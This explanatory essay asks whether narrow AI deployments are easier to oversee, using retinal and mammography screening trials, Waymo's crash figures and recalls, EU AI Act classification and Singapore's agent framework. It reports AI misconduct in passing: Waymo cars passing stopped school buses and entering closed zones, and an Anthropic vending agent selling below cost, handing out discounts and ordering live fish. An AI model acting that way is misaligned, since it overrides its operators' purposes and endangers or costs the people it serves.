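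The main trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2018, enrolled 900 patients at ten US primary-care sites. The test flagged 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. It gave a result for 96.1% of patients. The accuracy figures leave out the other 3.9%, who may have been sicker than average. Cataracts, for example, blur photographs of the retina and are more common in older people.

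Rejections can be much more common in ordinary clinics. In 2020 Google researchers described a similar system in use in Thailand, where it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. Some patients whose images the system rejected had to travel to a specialist at another clinic, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong with the photograph.

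This restriction caused serious problems for the clinics, but it made oversight easier. Poor lighting is a form of distribution shift, and here it caused refusals that nurses noticed the same day. When the patient population changed during the pandemic, Epic's sepsis model kept producing scores, and nobody could tell from the scores alone whether they were still accurate.

### A trial with 106,000 women

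The best evidence on a narrow medical deployment comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

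The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had intended. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

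Fixed inputs and a clear outcome made this trial possible. Every examination was a mammogram, and every woman either did or didn't develop an interval cancer, so the researchers could compare the groups with a single count. The trial still needed 106,000 women, because the comparison depended on only about 175 interval cancers. A retailer that wanted an equally good trial of its chatbot would first have to decide what to count, because a reply about a refund and a reply about a swallowed cleaning product have no obvious outcome in common.

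Both groups had the same narrow task, so the trial compared two ways of doing it and doesn't show that narrowness made the AI safe. Every examination was also read by at least one radiologist. The trial tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), so a hospital that installs a later version can't assume the same results.

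The trial also shows why workload is hard to measure. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports the interim finding that AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%. If that figure counts readings, nearly nine in ten examinations went to one radiologist instead of two. Two radiologists still read the examinations the software rated most suspicious, which probably take longer to read, so the radiologists may have saved less than 44% of their time.

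### Where a driverless car may go

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its engineers intend it to operate, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. A company can start with a small domain and widen it as evidence accumulates, which gives outsiders a chance to see whether safety gets worse.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The figures below are cumulative. The middle row, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), was the first to include Atlanta.

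| Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with an airbag deployed | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Cumulative figures can hide a recent decline in safety, because most of the miles are old. But if the human crash rate per mile stayed about the same, Waymo's cars must have had roughly 77% to 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the latest 51 million miles to leave the overall reduction at 82%. Waymo's figures for each city are also reassuring. Its cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta, within the range for its other four areas (0.52 to 0.86). The human rate in Atlanta was 6.44.

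Driving in more varied conditions therefore doesn't seem to have made the cars crash more. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, but Waymo chooses where and when to expand, and presumably picks places where it expects the cars to do well. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmarks leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

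In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo recalled its software because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole fleet, though an earlier report gave 3,871. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

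Waymo's cars had earlier driven past stopped school buses on ordinary city streets in Atlanta and Austin. The company said it finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but nearly a year later the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that, according to the regulator, most of the known incidents happened after 17 November. Waymo's recall filing had mentioned no collisions, so these incidents would not have affected the company's crash figures.

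An operational design domain specifies the roads and weather in which a car may operate, but what happens on those roads still varies a great deal. School buses and police officers' hand signals are rare compared with traffic lights, so a car can handle them badly and still have a very low average crash rate. Narrowing a deployment helps most when overseers can name the dangerous condition and the system can detect it. California could act quickly because a car can detect whether it is on a freeway, but an order to avoid unusual situations would have been much harder to follow.

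### Narrow purposes in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts a similar idea into law. Its strictest general duties apply to high-risk systems, such as programs for ranking job applicants. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

General-purpose systems don't fit this scheme easily, because their providers describe so many uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this requirement may be hard to meet, since many providers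 mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

The law firm Arthur Cox points out that having a person review the outputs wouldn't take a system out of the high-risk group either, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Providers who want to avoid the stricter duties therefore have to restrict the system's uses, and sending exceptions to people isn't enough. A company that starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants can also become responsible for the provider's duties.

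Most of this is not yet binding, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, and support for staff to learn about AI | February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including many on transparency | August 2026 |
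| A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2028 |

The Commission has until August 2027 to publish final guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Nobody can yet measure whether narrowing a system's purpose makes it easier to oversee under these rules.

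The approach may not suit agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a system's boundaries can be set when it goes into use and its risks will stay fairly stable afterwards. They also criticise the requirement that high-risk systems be accurate. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision to compare its choices with. Restricting that agent to housing would narrow its purpose but would not make its work easy to check.

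Wang and colleagues, in their paper on task-specific and general-purpose AI, nevertheless recommend regulating uses and their effects instead of models. Rules for a model have to cover everything from children's stories to legal drafting, and they tend to rely on technical measures, such as computing power, that poorly predict harm in any one use. This is a good argument for regulating deployments, but a provider can write a narrow purpose into its documents without limiting what the system can do.

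### Singapore's limits on agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), puts more emphasis on technical limits. It separates an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide its own steps. It recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, having it follow set procedures where possible, and running risky work in a closed environment. It also recommends access controls over instructions, so if an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should make the tool unavailable instead of telling the agent not to use it.

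One of its case studies covers Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle requests to its own IT department. Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms |
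| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the accounts | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | People only |

A reviewer also audits a sample of the agent's work on the first group every two weeks. This is sensible because otherwise only the user would see those cases.

Dayos asked three questions, which covered damage, reversibility and ease of review but not variety. Those are rival explanations for where oversight fails. The requests that the agent handles alone seem repetitive, so ranking requests by variety might have given a similar result. The case study gives no error rates from before or after the limits were set, so it can't show whether they helped. People still handle 40% of the requests, and those are presumably the slow ones.

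Narrowing each agent can make the whole system more complicated. IMDA advises companies to use several agents with narrow, clear rules instead of one all-powerful agent. It also counts having several interacting agents as a risk factor, because they can affect one another in unexpected ways. A company that splits one broad agent into ten narrow ones would find each one easier to test, but it would also have to test what happens when one passes a mistake to the next.

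### What narrowing costs

The most obvious drawback of narrowing a deployment is that the system becomes less useful. People buy a general chatbot because it can help with requests that nobody listed in advance, and each restriction rules out some of those requests. In the incidents that ROGUE-AI rebuilt, requiring approval prevented the harm but left more tasks unfinished. That loss may be justified when the system is working on a live database, but not when it is writing a birthday verse.

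People may also find ways around the limits. If the retailer's chatbot refuses to help with a difficult complaint, an employee may paste the customer's message into a personal account with another chatbot. The official log would then show a narrow deployment with few problems, while the varied work continued unmonitored. Researchers who compared the log before and after the restriction would wrongly count this as a success. To avoid that error, they would have to follow the work itself, including what employees do with requests the chatbot refuses.

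Finally, a narrow deployment may still run on a general model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude's job was to stock items people wanted, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

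The business had about as narrow a purpose as a business can have, but employees could type anything and the agent could order almost anything. A price floor in the ordering software would have stopped the agent from selling below cost, and a list of permitted products would have stopped it from ordering the fish. But a fixed list would also have stopped the agent from finding the speciality drinks that employees asked for, which it had done well.
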